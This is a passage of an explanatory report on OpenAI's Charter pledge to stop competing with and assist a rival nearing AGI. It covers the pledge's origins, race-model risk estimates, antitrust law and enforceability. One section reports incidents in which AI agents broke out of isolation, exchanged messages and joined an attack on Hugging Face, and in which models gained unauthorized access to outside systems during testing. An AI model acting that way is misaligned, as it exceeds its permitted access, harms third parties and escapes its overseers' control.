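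The case-by-case agreements are supposed to settle all of this, so little can happen until the rival has signed one. The rival could refuse or demand terms that OpenAI would never accept, and lawyers on both sides would have to consider competition law. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a deal for the two companies to probe each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage. They had managed an exchange of that kind in 2025. If they can't agree on testing, they would find it far harder to agree on handing over researchers and data centers.

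Looser cooperation seems easier. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Nothing suggests that any of the three discussed dropping out of the race.

OpenAI would decide nearly all of these questions itself. The pledge doesn't provide for an arbitrator or outside forecaster, and the rival's only formal role would be to accept or reject an agreement. The decision would probably fall to the board of the for-profit company and to the OpenAI Foundation above it, and the two share almost all their directors. A company serious about keeping the promise could reduce its own discretion now by choosing forecasters and publishing a draft agreement before it had a particular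 rival in mind.

### Where the pledge came from

OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, and Willison found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI had little to lose by promising to stand aside in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit with no shareholders and no product that millions of people used. The most obvious candidate to overtake it was DeepMind, which Google already owned.

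The idea came at least partly from Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he cofounded Anthropic. Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation describes notes in which Amodei advocated a "merge and assist" clause. Under his version, OpenAI would stop competing with a company that came closer to building AGI safely and would donate its resources to it. This goes further than the Charter, which mentions neither a merger nor a donation. Amodei's version also specifies that the comparison is about who is closer to building AGI *safely*, which the Charter leaves open.

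According to the same summary, the clause was Amodei's top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's investment in 2019. The notes give only his side, and he now runs a competitor. But his concern is understandable, because an investor has little reason to pay for research that OpenAI might later give to someone else, and it can ask for contract terms that prevent this. Each such contract limits what OpenAI is free to give away. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, for example, probably covers anything OpenAI would share with a rival.

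### Does OpenAI still stand by it?

Altman's *Our principles*, which OpenAI published on April 26, 2026, doesn't mention stop-and-assist. Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest it comes to the old pledge is under resilience, where Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before OpenAI goes any further.

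This is a prediction and, unlike the Charter's sentence, does not commit OpenAI to any particular action. It also describes a different kind of cooperation, in which several developers would work on a problem together and then presumably go back to competing. The developers would not need to be especially careful, and OpenAI would not need to be behind. Such periods of collaboration might well happen more often than a stop-and-assist agreement.

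Altman's new statement doesn't mention OpenAI's 2018 Charter or claim to replace it, and OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company to keep the Charter. Not For Private Gain confirmed in September that the Charter was still online and still included the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change since, so the pledge formally stands as of early December 2026. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, treated the statement as an update of the Charter, but the article's heading that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" goes too far.

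OpenAI hardly mentions the pledge. In its June policy agenda, it wrote that the five new principles guide its work. Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how OpenAI now regards the older pledge, and asked the company to explain in its first annual report whether it remains committed and what it has done to prepare. The request is reasonable by OpenAI's own standards, because Altman promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change."

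On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's latest proposals, *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposals praise commercial competition because it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." A company that believes this has a reason not to stop competing with any other developer.

Altman and Brockman want all developers to accept shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would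 happen to a company that ignored it.

OpenAI says that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost." The Charter addresses the same fear of racing, but by having one company stop competing. Shared limits would be less demanding for OpenAI and could also restrain the leader. But every serious competitor would have to agree to them, whereas stop-and-assist needs only OpenAI and the project it means to help.

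### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarizes a blogger's March 2026 argument that OpenAI had met its Charter's condition and should stop competing. The blogger argued that Altman's predictions had shortened to roughly two years until AGI, and that OpenAI's best models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. The blogger made the argument mainly to illustrate the gap between OpenAI's founding ideals and its economic incentives.

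The argument has gaps. Altman's forecasts are mostly about when AGI will exist, or when OpenAI will have it, but the trigger concerns a rival. The leaderboards compare released models, and developers have stronger ones internally. Rankings can also change within weeks, and no company could shut down its research program each time it fell to third place. Still, the conclusion was more reasonable than it may sound, because if AGI really was about two years away and a rival was ahead, that rival's chance of building it within two years would have been about even.

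Since then, OpenAI's statements have made the probability part of the trigger easier to satisfy. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Tech Trenches, a technology blog, but a year later he expected OpenAI to have it by the end of 2026. If he is right, a rival only months behind OpenAI has much better than even odds of reaching AGI within two years.

Anthropic is at least that close. The Remote Labor Index is probably the best available match for the Charter's definition because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects that somebody paid for. In results that Anthropic published in November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the projects, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on about 21%. The top score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, so it rose almost 39 percentage points in about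 a year. Another 9 points would take Anthropic past half.

The index covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer, so a score above 50% would not by itself meet the Charter's definition of AGI. The lead also depends partly on the measure, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2, the same month. But OpenAI ranked no higher than second in a broader index by the research firm Artificial Analysis. Together with Altman's forecast, these results make it hard for OpenAI to argue that Anthropic has less than an even chance of building AGI by the end of 2028.

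OpenAI has a much better defense in the pledge's words "before we do". Altman expects OpenAI to reach AGI first, or at least very soon. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. If he is right, no rival can come close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and the pledge has expired without ever taking effect.

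Brockman was almost certainly premature by the Charter's definition. A model that matches professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects does not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches also argues that nothing in the launch showed that Astra had met the Charter's definition. Axios reported that Brockman left it to users to decide whether the model qualified. An executive's personal opinion shouldn't be enough to end a public commitment, though the pledge contains no rule against it.

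The example trigger has therefore probably been met, in the sense that a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Whether the rival will be first is much less certain. A company judging its own position can nearly always find a reason to think it is ahead or soon will be, and OpenAI's large computing resources are a fairly good reason.

### Does Anthropic count as safety-conscious?

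Even if Anthropic is ahead, OpenAI's pledge applies only if Anthropic is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project." On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers were safety researchers and others wanted AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing.

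Amodei published an essay in September calling on the industry to slow down, and on November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. These steps cost money but may not delay dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone them by only two or three days.

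Anthropic has also had accidents. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. It calls OpenAI's own incident, which the company disclosed in July 2026, arguably the most serious. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

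Anthropic very probably counts as safety-conscious under the Charter, because the Charter's test is whether a project takes the danger seriously. Anthropic could meet that test even if the signers of the November statement are right that it is not safe. OpenAI would find it awkward to disagree. If a company that delays training and constantly warns about catastrophe isn't safety-conscious, then OpenAI, which has paused its own training for similar reasons and had a worse accident, probably isn't either.

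OpenAI has a better case for refusing if what matters is whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. OpenAI could accept that Anthropic cares about safety and still believe that it is no more careful than OpenAI. The benefit of ending the race would then have to justify helping Anthropic. The Charter seems to treat that benefit as enough, since it gives the race as the reason for the pledge.

### When OpenAI nearly merged with Anthropic

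OpenAI's board once discussed merging with a competitor, though not because of the Charter's trigger. On November 17, 2023, the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Over the next few days, they talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies.

Accounts differ on who proposed the merger. According to news reports at the time, OpenAI's board approached Amodei, who turned down both the merger and the job of replacing Altman. But in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had made the proposal. Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman. He didn't know whether Anthropic or Helen Toner, another director, had contacted the other first.

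Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea because he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. He remembered the other directors as much more favorable, especially Toner. The board held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. According to Sutskever, Anthropic then raised practical obstacles and the proposal went no further. His testimony is one participant's memory of a chaotic weekend almost two years earlier, so some details may be wrong.

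Meanwhile, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The letter was about Altman's dismissal, and many signers probably knew nothing about the talks with Anthropic. Altman returned within days.

Sutskever also confirmed that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Her remark has some support in the Charter, where OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome," but many people found it shocking, and most of OpenAI's employees disagreed with it.

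The pledge did not apply to Anthropic in November 2023, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was still widely considered the best model available. The proposed merger between the two companies is still the closest thing to a test of the pledge. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to pursue a merger, but they could not make employees work for a company they hadn't chosen. If OpenAI ever tried to "start assisting" a rival, its researchers would be among the most valuable things it could offer, and they could leave for a competitor that was still competing. Any serious plan to assist a rival would have to win them over beforehand.

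### Has anyone else promised the same?

No other frontier developer, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, appears to have made a stop-and-assist pledge. Anthropic has not adopted one, even though Amodei, its chief executive, fought for OpenAI's. In the September essay, Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim reports, but he did not offer to stop if a careful rival pulled ahead.

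OpenAI therefore gives up some of its chance of winning without a matching promise from any rival. For example, OpenAI has said it will help Anthropic if Anthropic gets close to AGI first, but Anthropic is free to keep racing if OpenAI gets close first.

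## Would joining the leading project be safer, and would it be lawful?

A developer's help to the leader can range from no longer competing with it to merging with it. OpenAI's Charter leaves the form of the help to later agreements. The table lists the main options in order of how much the developer would hand over.

| Form of help | What the leader gains | What the helper gives up |
|---|---|---|
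| Standing down | More time before the nearest rival catches up | Its chance of winning, and probably many investors and staff |
| Sharing safety research | Methods, test results and warnings about dangerous behavior | Little, unless the findings reveal how its models work |
| Lending staff or computing power | Faster work on safety, capability or both | Much of its own research while the loan lasts |
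| Licensing models | A second advanced system to use, study or build on | Secrets that it can't take back |
| Full merger | All of the above and a lasting end to the rivalry | Its independence |

A developer that stops competing transfers nothing to the leading project, yet it may give up more than if it had lent staff or chips, because it loses its chance of winning the race. A developer that only shares safety research gives up much less, but the race continues at the same speed.

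How the leader uses borrowed chips matters more than how many it borrows. The labs in Gan's model devote 5% of their computing power to safety research and 50% to capability research. If a rival of equal size lent the leader a fifth of its chips for safety work alone, the leader would have five times as much computing power for safety research as before. Using the same chips for capability research would increase the computing power for that work by only 40%.

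The options also differ in how easily the helper can reverse them. It can recall its staff and chips, and it can restart its own research if the leader turns out to be careless, though it will have fallen further behind. Sharing a model is irreversible once the leader has copied it, and a merger is almost as hard to undo.

### From three competitors to two

In the race model, the leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. The lead is usually longer when there are fewer competitors. The table applies the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to races with different numbers of firms, setting maximum capability (μ) to 2 and enmity to 0.5.

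| Competitors | Average lead | Chance that the leader is fully safe | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 24% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 32% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 42% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 56% | 23% |

In the model, going from three competitors to two cuts the risk of disaster from about 32% to 23%. If only one project remains, the risk disappears because the project has nobody to outrun.

The drop to 23% is what to expect if one of the three firms leaves at random, but a stop-and-assist pledge doesn't work at random. If the firm in third place drops out, the leader still has the same rival just behind it, and the risk stays at 32%. If the firm in second place drops out, the leader's nearest rival is now the firm that was third, and the risk falls to about 5%. (If the leader itself left, the other two would on average be as close as the front two had been, so the risk would again be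 32%. The average of the three cases is 23%.)

In this model, a firm that keeps its promise to stand down therefore makes a large difference if it is in second place, but none if it is third. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI's departure would have left Anthropic and Google still racing each other for the lead. A third-place firm could still make a difference by helping the leader, since any added capability widens the lead.

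The second-placed firm may even gain by stopping. When the leader is ahead by 0.25 and no third firm is close, the follower's payoff is 0.25 if both race, but 0.5 if it stands down permanently and lets the leader be fully safe. The follower would do better still by promising to stand down and then returning once the leader had slowed down to be careful. The leader can therefore slow down only if it is confident that the follower won't come back, and a public statement of good intentions is unlikely to give it that confidence.

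The formula leaves out time. Risk in the formula depends on how careful the winner is and not on when it finishes, so extra staff and chips for the leader count as pure gain. In practice, they would also bring the dangerous stage closer. Suppose the leader is 24 months from AGI and a rival's chips cut that to 16. The leader could spend the eight months saved on testing. If it finishes early instead, governments and outside safety researchers have eight fewer months to prepare. An assistance agreement would need to specify what the leader must do with the time it saves, and OpenAI's pledge doesn't address this.

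### The case against a single project

Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that he saw two main dangers in AI: losing control of the future to AI, and AI concentrating power in too few hands (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Joining the leading project may reduce the danger of losing control, but it makes concentrated power more likely. A project with no close rival could choose its customers, set its prices and decide whose values its models reflect. A windfall clause would not solve this, because it shares money but not control over those decisions.

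A supporter of joining can reply that racing doesn't reliably spread power either. If one company wins outright, the losers have no say, whereas a company that joins while the leader still needs help can ask for board seats or a veto over releases. This is a fair reply if the helper gets those terms in writing before handing over its staff and chips. Even then, the board seats would go to another AI company rather than the public.

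A single project also has nobody outside it who knows enough to catch its mistakes. Suppose three developers use the same flawed training method, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing the flaw. One developer alone would miss it 40% of the time, but all three would miss it only about 6% of the time. However, if each of the three releases a system with an independent 10% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27%. Extra developers make the world safer only if they heed each other's warnings, and competitors in a hurry often won't. A joint project could keep some of the benefit by giving researchers from the developer that joins the job of finding faults and the authority to delay a release.

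The helper might also choose the wrong project. Suppose continuing to race carries a 30% risk of disaster, joining a careful leader 10%, and joining a careless one 50%. Joining is then safer only if the helper is more than 50% sure that the leader is careful. If a careless leader with twice the resources would carry a 70% risk, the helper would have to be more than two-thirds sure. The helper could reduce this risk by helping in stages. It could start with safety research and an inspection of the leader's work, then lend chips only if it was satisfied with what it found. It should hand over model weights last, if at all.

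The hardest objection to answer concerns rivals who haven't signed a pledge, especially in China. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. He said American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but the lead had shrunk to 4 to 6 months. He partly blamed distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Even if every American developer joined one project, its nearest foreign rival would be only about half a year behind.

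Joining forces might lengthen that lead. When several American companies have similar models, a Chinese lab can distill whichever is easiest to reach. A single project would have only one model to guard, and it could give only trusted partners early access. That would slow copying but not the progress Chinese developers make on their own, so a merger of American companies can't replace some kind of understanding with China.

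Most of these objections apply more strongly to a merger than to an arrangement in which the helper stops competing, lends staff for safety work and keeps the ability to restart its own project. Unfortunately, a leader has the most to fear from a helper that can restart.

### Stopping alone and agreeing to stop

Antitrust law, called competition law in most other countries, protects competition between companies. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are a classic example of these, and that a deal between developers to stop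 building and releasing AI could easily count as one.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to stop runs little risk under it. OpenAI's published pledge probably doesn't violate Section 1, because no rival has agreed to anything. The case-by-case agreements that would put the pledge into effect are riskier. If OpenAI signed a contract with Anthropic to leave the market, a court might well hold it unlawful without considering whether it made anyone safer.

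Felstead points out that the features that make a coordinated pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. Stop-and-assist has the same problem, because the leader needs a binding promise before it can safely slow down, and that promise would be the main evidence against both companies.

A promise to stand down might be less risky if a company made it to an independent body instead of its rival. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a related scheme in which a failed safety test at one developer leads others to pause work on similar models. In one version, each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

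Safety may not be much of a defense in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient toward an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. But the companies could spend years in court before finding out, and they would face triple damages if they lost.

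Sharing safety information carries much less legal risk than joining the leading project, because the companies continue to compete. Some exchange of information about security risks is presumably already lawful, according to Just Security, but lawyers are still cautious. Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

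Sharing information can lead to coordination that is legally riskier. Suppose one developer tells another that a certain kind of model has helped testers design a pathogen. They have made no agreement if each then decides on its own to delay its next release, but they may have agreed to restrict output if they set a date together.

### Mergers and joint research

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the government can sue to stop one before it happens. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' market shares. They presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points and takes the total above 1,800. If companies with 30% and 20% of a market merged, the merger would add 1,200 points (2 × 30 × 20), and the new company's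 50% share would account for 2,500 by itself. A merger between two leading AI developers would probably exceed both limits by a wide margin.

*Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) points to another warning in the guidelines, about mergers that let a company restrict products or services its rivals need. That warning could apply to a merged AI developer that sold its models to smaller competitors.

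Companies can't always avoid merger law by hiring another company's staff and licensing its models instead of buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired much of the staff of Inflection, an AI company, and licensed its models. The UK's competition regulator treated this as a merger that year, but cleared it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to formal research ventures that notify the US government. A leading developer and one assisting it could use the Act for joint safety work, but it generally doesn't cover promises to stay out of other research. It would therefore protect the "assist" part of a pledge much better than the "stop" part.

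### European law

*AI & antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU law. Proposals to redistribute windfall profits and to assist a rival were among those that prompted the work. The paper concludes that several forms of cooperation could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

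Article 101 permits a restrictive agreement if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and does not allow the companies to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. An exchange of safety research could plausibly meet all four conditions. An agreement meant to leave one company alone at the frontier would probably fail the last condition, even if it made everyone safer.

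The EU can also block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. These rules apply to foreign companies that do business in Europe, so an American exemption would solve only part of the problem.

### The proposed American exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket, but by August they had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

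Some members of Congress want to go further and exempt AI companies from antitrust law. In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican representative, proposed an exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. In July he and three colleagues from both parties introduced a separate bill, whose Senate version is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No exemption appears to have become law.

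The July bill covers six kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would let companies share information and "assistance", which it defines to include software, hardware, data and personnel. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

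A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any part of its conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

The bill would protect the stopping in a stop-and-assist agreement more than the assisting. OpenAI could argue that ending its training runs limited development to reduce a covered risk. But under the bill, the leader could use OpenAI's chips only for security purposes, such as testing a model for dangerous behavior, not simply to finish AGI sooner. If OpenAI took shares in the leader as payment, it would also struggle to show that safety was its only purpose. The table shows how each form of help would probably fare.

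| Form of help | Current US law | Under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standing down without an agreement | Lawful | No exemption needed |
| Agreeing with the leader to stand down | At serious risk of being illegal per se | Lawful after notice, if reducing a covered risk is the only purpose |
| Sharing safety research | Usually lawful | Protected if it concerns a covered risk |
| Lending staff or chips, or licensing models | Depends on the terms and the effect on competition | Protected for security work only |
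| Full merger | Probably unlawful between two leaders | Probably no change |

A Just Security article supports the bill with a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption in 2015. The article was written by people whose organization advised the bill's sponsors on it, so it isn't neutral, but the comparison is good for sharing information. It is weaker for agreements to slow down, because the 2015 law didn't let companies agree to withhold a product.

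### The dispute over an exemption

The subject became much more contentious after Amodei published an essay in September that called for a slowdown and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued the executives' companies, claiming that these statements were part of an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable.

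*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. Public support for a rival's essay seems to be weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit shows how quickly even talk of slowing down can bring companies into court. The Associated Press reported that Altman had already said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

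FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The administration had been friendlier to a narrower kind of cooperation in April, when it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

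The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect them from newer competitors. Most antitrust specialists who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. One cited industries' long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many wanted official guidance, perhaps through business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller sees more room for safety coordination under existing law than the debate suggests.

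Guidance from federal agencies would probably be enough for sharing safety research. It would be much less useful to a company that wanted to agree with a rival to leave the market, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The September lawsuit could have gone ahead even with such guidance.

Felstead prefers a law that requires every developer to stop when its models reach specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. The law would also restrain the leader, as would the shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November.

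### Joint projects

Governments could instead create a joint project, and proposals for an international AI laboratory often take CERN, the European particle physics center, as their model. Member countries would pay for the work, and under some versions only the laboratory could train the most capable systems. If China joined, the project would remove the close foreign rival that a merger of American companies leaves in place. It would also divide control among governments. But the members would have to negotiate a treaty while the race continued, and the leading companies would have to give up their most valuable work. A single laboratory would also have the same shortage of outside critics as a merged company.

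A smaller group of countries could start without waiting for everyone. Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, gave members financial stakes and votes linked to those stakes. An AI project modeled on Intelsat could let the United States keep a leading role in return for sharing ownership. Countries that did not join could still race against the project.

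Bostrom's open global investment model would leave AGI development to companies but invite investors from around the world to buy shares in them. People and governments that owned shares in the winning company would have less reason to fear its success, much as rivals have less to fear when they value the causes named in a windfall clause. The model needs far fewer new institutions than an international laboratory, and it doesn't require competitors to merge or stop. But because they could keep competing, it would not by itself lengthen anyone's lead. It would also give the most to people who can already afford shares, unless governments or charities bought shares for everyone else.

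## Who could enforce these pledges?

Even a lawful pledge achieves little if nobody can enforce it. Who can enforce a pledge depends mainly on its legal form. The table lists five forms, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Legal form | Example | Who can sue | What a court could order | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published principle | OpenAI's Charter in 2018 | Usually nobody | Usually nothing | The company |
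| Contract | A windfall clause | The distributor | Payment of the sum owed | Company and distributor together |
| Term in the certificate of incorporation | OpenAI's duty to consider only its mission on safety | Shareholders, within limits | An end to the breach | Directors and shareholders; for some terms at OpenAI, also its Foundation |
| Agreement with a public authority | OpenAI's restructuring agreements | State attorney general | Compliance | Company and attorney general together |
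| Statute | California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Fines | The legislature, though companies write their own safety frameworks |

### A published principle

OpenAI made the stop-and-assist pledge to the world at large, so no rival has an ordinary contract to enforce.

A rival could try promissory estoppel, a rule that lets a court enforce a promise without a contract. The company that made the promise must have had reason to expect others to rely on it, someone must have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. If Anthropic had slowed its research because it expected OpenAI to stop competing, it would have to persuade a court that relying on such a vague pledge was reasonable, and it would probably lose.

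A company can also withdraw a principle as easily as it published it.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the best-known attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. Musk cofounded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use a gift for the purpose the donor intended. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he claimed to have given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The case did not concern the stop-and-assist pledge, but another donor could try the same argument to enforce that pledge.

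In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Elon Musk's lawsuit continued. She considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. Without a trust, Musk would have had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company.

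The judge nevertheless let the case go to trial. Her January 2026 order (available on FindLaw) denied OpenAI's request to dispose of four claims before trial: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, promissory fraud and unjust enrichment. She also ruled that Musk had not lost his standing by donating through an intermediary.

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue, according to Fortune (2026), and the jurors believed he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. They also did not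 decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

If Musk had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Musk says he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

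The verdict leaves the charitable trust argument open, but few people could use it, since most of the people OpenAI promised to benefit have never given it money. OpenAI's lawyers said that even Musk's $38 million came with no conditions. A donor who gave before OpenAI published its pledge in April 2018 could hardly claim that the gift depended on OpenAI keeping it.

The time limit for suing is also a problem, because companies tend to move away from their principles gradually. A donor may have too little evidence to sue at the first sign of change, and may miss the deadline while waiting for more. A breach of the stop-and-assist pledge would be easier to date, because it would happen when OpenAI declined to help a rival that qualified. But OpenAI could make that decision privately, and outsiders might never learn when it did.

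### A contract with a distributor

A windfall clause would be easier to enforce, because the distributor also signs it and could sue for any money the company failed to pay.

American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A bare promise of a gift doesn't meet this test, but the distributor could supply consideration by agreeing to set up charitable programs and publicize the company's giving. Even without consideration, a promise to donate to charity is binding under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. California and New York are stricter and require that somebody has acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor or persuading other companies to sign would meet this requirement.

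The small payments due before a windfall would strengthen the distributor's case by showing that the company meant to be bound. In one of the Restatement's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two. The estate owes the rest because the university continued its fundraising campaign in reliance on the promise. A distributor that had spent years hiring staff and planning programs would be in a similar position.

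OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing yet under the 2020 brackets, so they would not create this kind of evidence. A fixed payment of perhaps $1 million a year from the date of signing would create it cheaply.

An agreement by OpenAI to stop competing with a rival and assist it would also be a contract, and the rival could sue if OpenAI broke it. But OpenAI has not signed one, and a court would not enforce an agreement that violated antitrust law. Courts also generally refuse to make people work for an employer against their will, so the rival might get computing power or compensation but not the work of OpenAI's researchers.

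### May directors sign a windfall clause?

Directors must act in the company's interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this mainly under the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts give directors wide freedom to make decisions they reasonably believe are good for the company. The courts have allowed corporate gifts on the theory that such gifts benefit the company, even when the benefit is intangible or uncertain.

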